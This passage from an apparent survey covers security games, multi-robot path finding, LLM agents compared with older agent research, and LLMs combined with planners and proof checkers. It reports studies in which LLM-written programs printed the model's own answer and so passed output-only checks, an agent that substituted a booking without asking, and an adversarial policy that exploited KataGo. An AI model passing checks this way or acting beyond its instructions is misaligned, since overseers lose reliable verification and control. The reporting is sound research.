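Pita and colleagues calculated that three dog units on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six assigned to terminals uniformly at random. On one Friday, the police scored 1.37 with three units on ARMOR's schedule and −1.47 with six assigned at random. But this calculation assumes that the model's values are right and that attackers respond perfectly to the schedule. Uniform random assignment is also easy to beat, as the car park example shows.

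Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, two of whom had helped to develop ARMOR, collected other evidence in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (2010). In laboratory games, paid volunteers played attackers trying to take gold defended by pirates. ARMOR's strategies for the pirates beat uniform random ones in every condition, including when the volunteers couldn't observe the defence beforehand. At the airport, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints in January 2009 turned up firearms, including 22 guns in a single stop. This is encouraging, but nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints, or how many the old schedule would have found.

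Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had measured how many attackers ARMOR deterred or what it cost to deploy. Switching it on and off on different days would give better evidence, but they consider this impractical at best and unethical at worst. Comparing the airport before and after ARMOR would be misleading, because the police received a bigger budget and started running several checkpoints at once.

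They still conclude that strong evidence favors ARMOR over the previous methods. That seems right, since the police had been using one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating order, which a patient attacker could have recorded. The evidence doesn't show how much safer the airport became. In *Stackelberg Security Games*, Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018) rank applications of this kind among the most successful real-world uses of game theory.

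### Finding paths for many robots

Robots can block one another even when they have the same owner and share all their information. *Multi-agent path finding* is the problem of moving many robots to their destinations without collisions, usually in the least total travel time. Many warehouses use robots to carry shelves to the people who pack orders, and Koenig and colleagues chose automated warehousing as their case study in combining AI techniques.

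A* can plan for all the robots as a single agent, but the search space is very large. If each robot can move in four directions or wait, ten robots have $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, joint moves at each step. On a floor with 1,000 free cells, they also have about $10^{30}$ possible joint positions.

*Conflict-based search*, which Guni Sharon and colleagues introduced in 2012, plans for each robot separately and deals with collisions only when they arise. For example, two robots could collide if one needs to go two cells east, the other needs to go two cells south, and their paths cross in the middle.

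1. The algorithm finds the shortest path for each robot while ignoring the other. Each path takes two steps, for a total of 4.
2. It checks the paths and finds that both robots would be in the middle cell at step 1.
3. It creates two alternatives. In one, the red robot may not be in that cell at step 1. In the other, the same rule applies to the blue robot.
4. It replans only for the robot with the new rule. That robot waits for one step, which raises the total to 5 in either alternative.
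5. It takes the alternative with the lowest total and checks it again. There are no more collisions, so it stops.

No collision-free solution puts both robots in the middle cell at step 1, so every such solution obeys at least one of the two rules. Splitting the problem therefore never loses a solution. Because the algorithm always continues with the best remaining alternative, the first collision-free set of paths it finds is optimal.

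The number of alternatives can grow quickly. If 30 pairs of robots cross like this in different parts of the warehouse, the basic algorithm has to examine about a billion alternatives before it finds the best solution, even though making every red robot wait would solve the problem. Later versions avoid much of this work by using a heuristic, as A* does, to estimate how much delay the remaining collisions will cause. The basic algorithm finds a solution whenever one exists, but if none does, as when two robots need to swap places in a corridor with no room to pass, it keeps adding rules forever. A separate test can rule out such cases first.

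Finding the best paths is NP-hard, so large warehouses need faster methods that don't guarantee the best paths. These methods also need to keep planning, because a robot gets a new destination as soon as it reaches the old one. In 2021, Jiaoyang Li and colleagues published a method that resolves collisions only for the next few steps and then replans. It coordinated up to 1,000 robots in a simulated warehouse where they filled nearly 39% of the free cells. The League of Robot Runners, a competition that started in 2023, included larger problems. He Jiang and colleagues, who won it, describe problems with as many as 10,000 robots and about one second to plan each step. For comparison, Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, though its robots are spread over hundreds of buildings.

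### Multi-agent reinforcement learning

Researchers in multi-agent systems studied learning from the beginning, but it was not their main interest at first. According to AAAI, *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which several agents learn in the same environment, has since become the largest area in the field.

Learning is harder when there are other agents, because they are part of each agent's environment and they are changing too. Suppose the guard and the attacker at the airport each choose the best reply to the other's last move. The guard stands at the terminal, so the attacker switches to the car park. The guard follows, the attacker returns to the terminal, and the cycle repeats. If each instead chooses the best reply to the other's average behaviour so far, the averages settle down. The guard ends up at the terminal three quarters of the time, the same answer as before, and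 the attacker chooses the terminal a quarter of the time. Mathematicians have proved that this second method works in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but it can fail in other games.

When cooperating agents share one reward, it does not show how much each agent contributed. If ten robots share a reward for the day's deliveries, a robot that blocked a corridor all afternoon gets the same reward as the rest. A common remedy is to train the robots with a program that tracks what all of them are doing and estimates each one's contribution. After training, each robot acts on its own observations.

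The best-known successes are in games. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players of the strategy game StarCraft II. It first learned from records of human games, then played against many earlier versions of itself and opponents trained to find its weaknesses. This helped keep it from cycling through the same strategies, like the guard and the attacker.

AAAI nonetheless argues that the area as a whole lacks a clear direction or application. It suggests that the area is popular partly because researchers can run experiments quickly without expensive hardware. The judgement on applications is a little harsh, but learning by trial and error does need an environment where agents can fail many thousands of times. They can't do that in a real airport, and a simulation of one would depend on guesses about how terrorists behave.

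In 2024, Jiang and colleagues used supervised learning to train a neural network to imitate a search-based planner for warehouse robots. On six maps with up to 10,000 robots, the network completed 16% more deliveries on average than the best search-based method they compared it with. It also beat their own winning entry from a competition. A hand-written procedure still checked every step for collisions.

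## Agents built on language models and the earlier agent research

Around 2023, developers began building agents in which a large language model chooses the actions, and companies were soon selling them as "agentic AI". Many researchers who had studied agents since the 1990s saw this as their own subject under a new name. Whether the newer developers are repeating old work depends on how similar their agents are to the earlier ones and on whether the earlier results would have helped them.

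### How a language model agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a program around it that offers it *tools*, which are functions such as a web search or a command to drive. The model requests a tool by writing its name and settings in a fixed format, and the program runs it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define such an agent by its language model, its possible tool calls, its memory, and a function $\pi$ that picks the next call from the history $h_t$ of everything so far. If $\alpha_t$ is the call at step $t$ and $o_t$ is the result, then

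$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$$

where $\oplus$ means adding the call and its result to the end of the history.

For the delivery robot at town B, the history starts with a description of its tools and the sentence "Deliver package 7 to C". The model outputs `drive(b,c)`, and the program tries it and adds the result, "road closed", to the history. Given the longer history, the model then outputs `drive(b,d)`. Nobody had to write a plan for closed roads. But a model can only take in a limited amount of text, so the program eventually has to shorten the history. If it removes the line about the closure, the robot may well drive back to the closed road.

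| | BDI agent | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | A list of facts that the interpreter updates | The text of the history, plus whatever the model absorbed in training |
| Goals | Entries that trigger plans | Sentences in the instructions |
| Commitments | A stack of unfinished plans, with fixed rules for dropping them | At most a written to-do list, which the model may ignore |
| Possible courses of action | Plans that somebody wrote | Any sequence of tool calls |
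| What people can inspect | All of the above | The history and the calls, but not readily why the model chose them |

The two designs also allow different guarantees. If no plan in a BDI robot's library uses the old bridge, the robot will never cross it. A language model agent might cross it even if its instructions firmly forbid it. The developer can restore the guarantee by making the `drive` tool reject any call that would use the bridge, but this works only for rules that a program can check one call at a time, unlike a rule such as "Don't annoy the customer".

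Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, argue that an agent that always does something can be worse than one that sometimes gives up. In their example, an agent has to book an appointment with someone who turns out to be busy, so it books one with someone else. A traditional agent with no suitable plan would have stopped and asked. If other agents have already acted on the wrong booking, someone has to work out which of their actions to undo.

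### Old and new protocols

The two best-known protocols for language model agents are Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from April 2025. MCP standardises how an agent reaches tools and data, while A2A standardises how agents find one another and hand over tasks. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes A2A's *Agent Card*, a machine-readable file that lists an agent's identity, its abilities, the kinds of input and output it handles, and how callers must authenticate themselves. Another agent can read the card, delegate a task and follow its progress. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) considers this more important than the ability to exchange messages.

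Much of this appeared in earlier agent research. Managers and contractors in the contract net were exchanging task descriptions and progress reports in 1980, and FIPA's platforms had a directory where agents listed their services.

The way a message gets its meaning has changed. FIPA-ACL had 22 types of message, each with a formal definition. A2A gives a task a formal structure, but the request inside it can be in ordinary language, which the receiving model has to interpret. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the latest stage of a long shift. Developers first defined meaning in the agent platform, then in the data (with the Semantic Web), and now leave it to the model. They no longer have to agree on an ontology in advance, which was a large part of the work of building the earlier systems.

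It also loses some useful distinctions. Suppose you want to avoid a visitor, and your agent asks the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. As Dignum and Dignum point out, you want an answer only if the host's agent can look it up, not if it has to ask the visitor and explain why. In the older languages these are different types of request. You can make the same distinction in English, but you have to think of it, and the other model has to interpret it correctly.

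Liu (2026) argues in *The Civilization Framework* that the older agent communication languages died out because the meanings they defined depended on a sender's beliefs, which nobody could check, and because they had heavy ontologies and fit poorly with the web. The newer standards leave most meanings undefined, and neither the old nor the new ones get a group of agents to agree on anything. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025) criticizes MCP and A2A for this, saying that they deliver messages reliably but "stop short of coordination".

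### The charge of reinvention

Botti argues that "agentic AI" and "multiagentic AI" are new labels for intelligent agents and multi-agent systems, respectively. One IBM example he criticizes, a system that saves energy by coordinating separate agents for a home's thermostat, lights and appliances, is an ordinary multi-agent system. He worries that developers who don't know the older research will repeat its mistakes. They have already produced dozens of frameworks whose agents can't easily work together, although agent researchers learned in the late 1990s that working together requires standards.

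Botti is plainly right about the vocabulary, but it is harder to say whether developers are missing anything useful. Dignum and Dignum address this more specifically in a table comparing ten ideas from the older research with current practice. They mark six as missing or nearly so: explicit beliefs, desires and intentions; mechanism design; negotiation; norms and institutions; trust and reputation; and voting. They find the other four (communication protocols, joint planning, game theory and reasoning about what other agents believe) only in a weak or improvised form. They suggest starting from a traditional agent and using language models for particular parts, such as the practical details of a complicated action, while the agent checks the result.

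Some of the table's judgments are too harsh. Developers do use voting, for example, and Kim and colleagues cite work in which voting helped a team of five agents score 89% on a test of short programming problems.

### The reply

Leaders of the older field have acknowledged its shortcomings. Virginia Dignum and Michael Wooldridge chaired the chapter on agents in AAAI's 2025 report. It describes a boom from the mid-1990s until about 2010–15, after which people began to ask why applications seemed "thin on the ground" despite the scientific results. The chapter lists some successes, including airport security, high-frequency trading, and simulations of financial crises and epidemics, and it traces Siri and Alexa partly to 1990s work on agents. But it also states that the field hasn't fully achieved its original aim of robust agents capable of complex coordination and long-term reasoning.

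Petrova and colleagues argue that individual agents lacked the general reasoning and adaptability to do anything valuable enough to make people adopt complicated standards. Language models supply much of that ability. Botti accepts this, and calls it a leap that a model can take an arbitrary instruction, break it into steps and write code to carry them out, whereas a BDI agent is limited to its library of plans.

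This explanation is convincing, but it doesn't show that the old ideas were wrong. If the agents were too weak for anyone to need the standards, the standards never had a fair test. Experiments with language model agents are now providing some of the missing evidence.

### One agent or several

A team usually uses more computation than a single agent, so a fair comparison has to control for that. Kim and colleagues gave single agents and four types of team the same tools, prompts and computing budget, and tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 0.631 on average, compared with 0.349 for a single agent, because its members could research different sources at the same time. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, a single agent scored 0.568 and every type of team did worse, with the lowest scoring 0.170.

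Their logs show why. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe, a second checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third did the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between agents used up the budget.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems*, give a theoretical reason to expect losses. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent has in front of it, and $M$ the messages that a team writes on the basis of $C$. Then

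$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The idea is simple. Anybody who has $C$ could write the messages too, and then answer exactly as their recipient would. The best possible answer from $C$ is therefore at least as good as the best possible answer from $M$.

Real models don't make perfect use of a long text, so a team of agents can still outperform a single agent by filtering it. But in Tran and Kiela's tests on questions that require several linked facts, the single agent matched or beat five team designs at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

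Other comparisons mostly agree. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a three-role team scored 0.015 higher than a single agent with the same number of model calls, a difference well within chance ($p = 0.80$). The team only tied the single agent when it used two to three times the computation. *The More the Better?* (2026) tested four models on a financial review task. Teams caught more masked defects than a single agent with two of the models but raised more false alarms with three. They clearly beat a majority vote over three single-agent runs with only one model.

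### Why teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 records from seven multi-agent systems, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. They sorted the failures into 14 types. About 44% of the failures came from the system's design, such as agents repeating finished steps. Another 32% came from misalignment between agents, such as one guessing instead of asking, and 24% came from poor checking or stopping too early. In one system, clearer role descriptions raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and a redesign with better checking raised it by 15.6 points.

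They doubt that MCP or A2A would fix the misalignment, and FIPA-ACL probably wouldn't either. An agent can send a well-formed message that omits a fact the receiving agent needs.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed discussions among agents running on open-weight models. In 94.9% of them the agents failed to recover from a mistake, and in 83.4% there were problems with how the group reached agreement. The first figure is high partly by definition, since a team that ends up wrong hasn't corrected itself. Their comparison with 500 successful discussions is more informative. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but a wrong framing of the problem persisted in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes. Many failures first appeared in the second round, just after the agents had seen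 one another's answers.

Pitre and colleagues also changed one feature of a team at a time while keeping the questions the same. Letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference. A hierarchy reduced switching back and forth between answers but not the number of failures, and assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect.

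That last result conflicts with *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which concludes from a review of other studies that roles and interaction protocols provide crucial support where models coordinate poorly on their own. Both could be right, because a role adds little in a debate, where every agent works on the same question, but may help more in a software project, where the agents have different jobs.

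Training can also reduce coordination failures, but only slightly so far. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied Cemri and colleagues' failure categories to conversations between small models. After training, the share of conversations with coordination failures fell from 67.8% to 62.0%, while the share with design failures stayed at about 88%.

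One old rule that has done better comes from voting systems, which often hide votes until everyone has voted so that nobody can wait and follow the others. Liu tested something similar on one language model, in 1,908 trials where it received a claim from another agent. When the model couldn't check the claim, it adopted a false one 54.2% of the time if the claim came first, and 31.6% of the time if it had already sealed its own answer. Liu treats these results as exploratory because a planned check on tool use failed, and part of the gap may come from prompts of different lengths. Being able to check claims had a much larger effect. When the model could fully verify them, it adopted false ones that came first only 4.2% of the time.

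### What carries over

The results that transfer best make no assumptions about what is inside an agent. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) lists problems that language model teams share with any network of computers, including conflicting versions of shared data and slow members that delay the rest. Singh's proposal to define messages by public commitments also transfers, because it needs only a record of what the agents sent. *GenCoord* (2026) applies a similar idea to pairs of language model agents with private information. One agent proposes a joint course of action, and if the other agrees, a program records the commitment and checks whether they carry it out.

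FIPA's definitions don't transfer to language model agents, because they refer to beliefs and intentions that these agents don't store. Methods that predict another agent's behaviour from its known architecture don't transfer either. Auction theory transfers in part. The proof that honest bidding is best in a second-price auction holds for any bidder that knows its own costs and acts on them, but a language model may not meet either condition.

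The Tileworld experiments on commitment may also apply to language model agents. The basic loop calls the model after every step, which makes the agent very cautious in Kinny and Georgeff's sense. In their experiments, cautious agents did worse than more committed ones in slowly changing worlds. Each call to a large model also takes time and costs money.

The disappointing results for teams are also weaker evidence against the older research than they seem. In most of these experiments, one developer splits a single job among several agents and could have given one agent all the information. Much multi-agent research was about agents with different owners, who have private information and conflicting interests. Tran and Kiela's inequality doesn't apply there, because no single agent has everything in $C$. If your agent has to buy something from a stranger's agent, you can't merge the two,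 and an Agent Card is only the stranger's own description of what their agent can do. The contract net had the same weakness because it relied on honest bids, and researchers developed auctions and reputation systems partly to deal with it.

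## Language models compared and combined with planners, solvers and proof checkers

A language model agent usually chooses one action at a time, but a language model can also write a whole plan first, as a planner does. Researchers can then check the language model's plan and the planner's plan against the same domain model. Planners easily outperformed language models in these comparisons until 2025. The best language models now solve about as many tasks as the best planners, though they use far more computing power and can't guarantee that their plans are valid. Developers can get that guarantee by combining a language model with a planner, a solver or a proof checker.

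### The finding that language models couldn't plan

In 2022, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University introduced PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models. Its best-known part consists of 600 problems from Blocksworld, an old test domain in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time. The problems are tiny, with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps.

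*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 produced valid plans for only about 12% of problems on average across several domains. An earlier version reported about 3% for older models. GPT-4 did better on Blocksworld alone, at about 34%. But when the researchers replaced the names of actions and relations with misleading words, which makes no difference to a planner, and gave no worked example, GPT-4 solved 1 problem out of 600.

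Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, concluded that language models retrieve something resembling plans from their training data instead of working out what each action does. They pointed out that a model spends the same time on each word however hard the problem is, which a real search couldn't do. They also cited experiments in which GPT-4 did worse on colouring problems when it criticised its own solutions, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

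The argument about time is much weaker for a *reasoning model*, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers and can write more of them for a harder problem. OpenAI released an early one, o1, in September 2024. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that a preview version solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocksworld problems, but 52.8% when the same problems used misleading names. It solved 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. Of 100 problems with impossible goals, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. Fast Downward solved all 600 original problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each, while o1 took 40 seconds and cost about 42 cents per problem.

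Classical planners still outperformed language models in early 2025. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine language models on 93 problems from five domains. The best two models each solved 63.4% of the problems, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved all but two.

### Language models catch up

The 2026 version of Corrêa and colleagues' study reversed this finding on much harder tasks. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools, and the program VAL checked its plans. The planners included Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, which had won the competition's satisficing and agile tracks. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

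| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled | GPT-5 | Scorpion Maidu | DecStar | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (rearranging blocks) | 34 | 31 | 21 | 29 | 26 | 28 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches to children with allergies) | 44 | 40 | 38 | 23 | 31 | 18 |
| Floortile (painting patterns on a floor) | 25 | 18 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 10 |
| Miconic (moving passengers by lift) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
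| Rovers (collecting samples and images) | 16 | 15 | 14 | 31 | 28 | 34 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes in a maze) | 15 | 14 | 15 | 22 | 17 | 21 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 45 | 44 | 45 | 30 | 38 | 15 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 30 | 34 | 27 | 33 | 32 | 33 |
| **Total out of 360** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **234** | **227** | **204** |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu is only 11 tasks, and a different choice of domains could easily have reversed it. Gemini beat all three planners in four domains and lost to the best of them in the other four.

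People find Spanner easy, but a planner can fail on it. A worker walks down a one-way corridor to a gate, picking up spanners on the way, and each spanner can tighten only one nut. A heuristic that ignores delete effects treats a used spanner as still usable, so one spanner appears to be enough for all the nuts. A planner relying on this heuristic can send the worker past spanners the worker will need later. In Miconic, by contrast, fetching passengers one at a time always works. The language models' main difficulty there was probably writing out plans of up to about 1,400 steps without a mistake.

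Scrambling the names still reduced the number of tasks solved. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 to 231. Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the scrambled domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from their structure, so it may have drawn on similar tasks from its training. However, it solved seven fewer tasks in those four domains and seven fewer in the four it never recognised, which suggests that recognising a domain didn't help much.

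The planners ran on a single processor core and usually finished within seconds when they succeeded. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Anyone who already has a PDDL description and a planner that can handle it has little reason to pay for a language model.

Later models have done well on problems that are hard for planners. In a test reported in *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld problems and all 48 problems about robots with grippers, averaging about 102 seconds per problem. The planner Fast Downward solved 13 of the Blocksworld problems and 7 of the gripper problems within 300 seconds. The researchers chose problems to overwhelm a planner, so the test can't show which is better on ordinary problems.

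### Shortest plans and impossible goals

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could find shortest plans in Blocksworld. They designed most of their tasks so that a formula gives the length of the shortest plan. Suppose the goal is a tower of $k$ blocks, the bottom one already stands on the table, and $d(b)$ other blocks cover each goal block $b$. Moving a block takes two actions, so the shortest plan has

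$$\sum_b 2\,d(b) + 2(k-1)$$

steps. In their simplest example, seven blocks cover one goal block and three cover the other, which gives $2 \times 10 + 2 = 22$ steps.

Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks, while A\* with an admissible heuristic solved none of the tasks within its 60-second limit. But in the series with a growing number of goal blocks, Gemini found a valid plan for about 58% of the tasks and a shortest plan for only 21%. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each starting tower, the share of tasks with a shortest plan fell to 10%.

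These results are weak evidence of a general ability to plan optimally. In the main series, anybody who knows the recipe "clear each goal block, then build the tower" can write a shortest plan without search. The planner didn't have this recipe and had only a minute, which is a short time for optimal planning.

Language models may also be weaker at judging what is possible. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models 1,040 questions about planning. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about whether an action is applicable and what it changes, but barely improved answers about whether a goal can be reached and which landmarks every plan must pass.

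The statistical model that best fitted these results multiplies two probabilities of success, one for each ability. If a language model has a 90% chance of success on one and a 20% chance on the other, it answers correctly 18% of the time, and perfecting the stronger ability raises this only to 20%. The largest language models in the study had 27 billion parameters, so models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro may not share this weakness. But even a much better language model can't prove that a goal is impossible by failing to find a plan, as a complete planner can.

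### Dividing the work

*Neuro-symbolic AI* usually means systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call it the most promising route to systems that both recognise patterns and reason robustly, and they reject the view that scaling up neural networks is enough. The planning results are some evidence against their position, because language models have improved without a planner's help. GPT-3.5 solved none of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved 20. The better argument for combining neural and symbolic methods is that a symbolic component can provide guarantees, though what it guarantees varies between systems.

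| What the learned model does | What provides the guarantee | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes plans | A plan checker | The plan works in the domain model |
| Writes a heuristic | The search algorithm, plus a proof if the plan must be shortest | The plan works in the domain model, and is shortest if there is a proof |
| Writes a domain model | The solver | The answer fits the domain model as written |
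| Evaluates positions in a game | The rules of the game | Every move is legal |
| Proposes a proof | A proof checker | The theorem follows from the axioms as stated |
| Answers a question | A solver | The translated answer follows from the translated rules |

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a language model generates a plan, checking programs report any errors, and the model uses that feedback to generate another. The system is sound if the checkers are, because it returns only plans that pass. It isn't complete, since the model may never generate a valid plan. In 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues reported that this approach solved 82% of a set of Blocksworld problems with models that did much worse alone.

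A planner can also repair a bad plan. In their 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues gave language models' plans to LPG, a planner that finds and removes flaws in a plan. LPG needed fewer search steps than when it started from an empty or random plan. In *Inspire or Predict?* (2025), Yu, Tang and colleagues split a large task into smaller ones for the planner Fast Downward and called a language model when the planner ran out of time. Asking the model to predict a useful intermediate state worked better than asking it to pick the next action from general knowledge.

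### Heuristics written by language models

A language model can write a heuristic once for a whole domain, and a planner can then use the heuristic on any number of tasks in that domain without calling the model again.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had language models each write 25 Python heuristics for each of eight domains, then kept the one that solved the most training tasks in each domain. The planner always explored the state with the lowest heuristic value next. With heuristics from DeepSeek-R1, it solved 373 of 720 new tasks, compared with 243 using FF's heuristic. It also solved more tasks than Fast Downward, a much faster planner, did with any of the traditional heuristics they tried. Generating all 200 heuristics with DeepSeek-R1 cost about $6.

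The chosen Blocksworld heuristic adds 1 for each misplaced block and 2 for every block on top of it. This can count the same block several times and overestimate the distance to the goal. An inaccurate heuristic can slow the search but can't produce an invalid plan, because the search applies only actions from the domain model. On Floortile, DeepSeek-R1's heuristic solved 4 tasks and FF's solved 10.

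Overestimates do matter if the plan has to be shortest, because A\* then needs an admissible heuristic. Testing can't establish that a heuristic is admissible in every state of every possible task, so someone has to prove it. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write both the heuristic and the proof in Lean, a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems. The proof must establish that the heuristic is 0 in every goal state and that, for every action $a$ leading from state $s$ to $s'$,

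$$h(s) \le c(a) + h(s')$$

No action lowers the heuristic by more than the action's cost. The heuristic falls from $h(s)$ to 0 along any plan from $s$, so the plan must cost at least $h(s)$.

The heuristic for the lift domain works just as well for a delivery truck. It is $2W + R + F$, where $W$ is the number of packages still waiting, $R$ is the number in the truck, and $F$ is the number of other towns the truck must visit. A waiting package must be loaded and unloaded, while a package in the truck only needs to be unloaded. For the truck at A with 100 packages to take from B to C, this gives $200 + 0 + 2 = 202$, which is the true cost. The max heuristic, which works for any domain, gave 3.

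GPT-5.6 Sol produced a heuristic and a proof for each of the 13 domains, averaging $17.30 and 70 minutes per domain. With five minutes per task, LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 test tasks, while the leading optimal planner, Scorpion, solved 272. Three of the domains were new and unpublished, so the model couldn't have memorised them, and LeanPlan solved 67 tasks there to Scorpion's 51. More than half of LeanPlan's overall lead came from the Spanner domain, where its heuristic detects when too few spanners are left. Scorpion was ahead in five domains.

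The proof guarantees a shortest plan only within the PDDL description, and only under assumptions such as "at most one block is directly on top of another". LeanPlan checks these assumptions before searching, and it rejected three test tasks that didn't meet them. The checks also exposed a mistake in one of the competition's training tasks, which listed a floor tile as clear although a robot was standing on it. Another robot could therefore move onto the same tile, so a planner could have returned a valid and provably shortest plan in which two robots collide.

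### Domain models written by language models

When a language model turns a request in ordinary language into a domain model, developers can treat interpreting the request and searching for a solution as separate problems. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) emphasises this advantage.

A language model asked only to translate a problem into a program may also try to solve it. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models to turn scheduling problems, logic puzzles and Blocksworld tasks into programs. Some programs used the SMT solver Z3 or a planner, and others did their own search in Python. The researchers told the models to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of 2,000 attempts the models started solving the problem while reasoning, and in most of those they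 reached a complete answer.

This was usually a waste, because the program worked out the answer again. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran reused at least part of the model's own answer, and 47 of these only printed it. A test that checks only the output can't detect this when the answer is right. When the model's answer was wrong, none of the programs that printed it could correct it, whereas about a third of the programs that searched independently found a correct answer.

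To prevent premature solving, Amonkar and colleagues hid the problem's values, such as the times when people are free, and supplied them only when the program ran. This removed 97% of the premature solving without reducing accuracy.

Using a solver doesn't stop the model from misunderstanding the problem. Of the 84 programs that searched independently after the model had reached a wrong answer, 37 returned the same wrong answer. The model had probably misread a constraint and written the misreading into the program, so the solver correctly solved the misread version.

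*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a planner to test whether generated descriptions can be executed. A planner will reject a description that refers to an undeclared object, but it will accept an action that unlocks a door without requiring a key. An optimal planner will even tend to use that action, because skipping the key makes the plan shorter. In an experiment from *Text2World* (2025), a language model that looked for errors of this kind in PDDL domains was right 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Newer models are presumably better, but people should still read the preconditions before they let a robot carry out the plan.

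### AlphaZero

Game programs combined learning and search long before language models could plan. Programmers gave DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and it learned each game by playing against itself. For each position $s$, a neural network estimated who would win and the probability $P(s,a)$ that each legal move $a$ was worth playing.

AlphaZero chose its moves with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which looks ahead along one line of play at a time. At each position on the way down, it followed the move with the highest value of

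$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average result so far after move $a$, $N(s)$ counts the visits to the position, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried the move, and $c$ controls how much the search explores. The second term favours moves that the network considers promising but the search has rarely tried. When the search reached a new position, the network evaluated it, and the program updated the averages along that line. After hundreds of such lines, AlphaZero played the move it had tried most often. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the final result of the game, which made the next round of searching better.

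In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then the leading conventional chess program, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Search still added a great deal to playing strength. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program of the same design, at 5,185 points with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

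Such a program's moves aren't guaranteed to be good. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported training an opponent to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program based on AlphaZero's method. The opponent didn't play Go especially well, but it won more than 97% of the games by causing KataGo to make serious blunders.

### Proofs and Lean

In mathematics, a learned model can search freely for a proof because a program can check the result. DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's approach to proofs in Lean, treating the statements still to be proved as positions and proof steps as moves. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

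Lean can check theorems about programs as well as pure mathematics. This one, adapted from an example by Pereira and colleagues, covers part of the truck heuristic:

```
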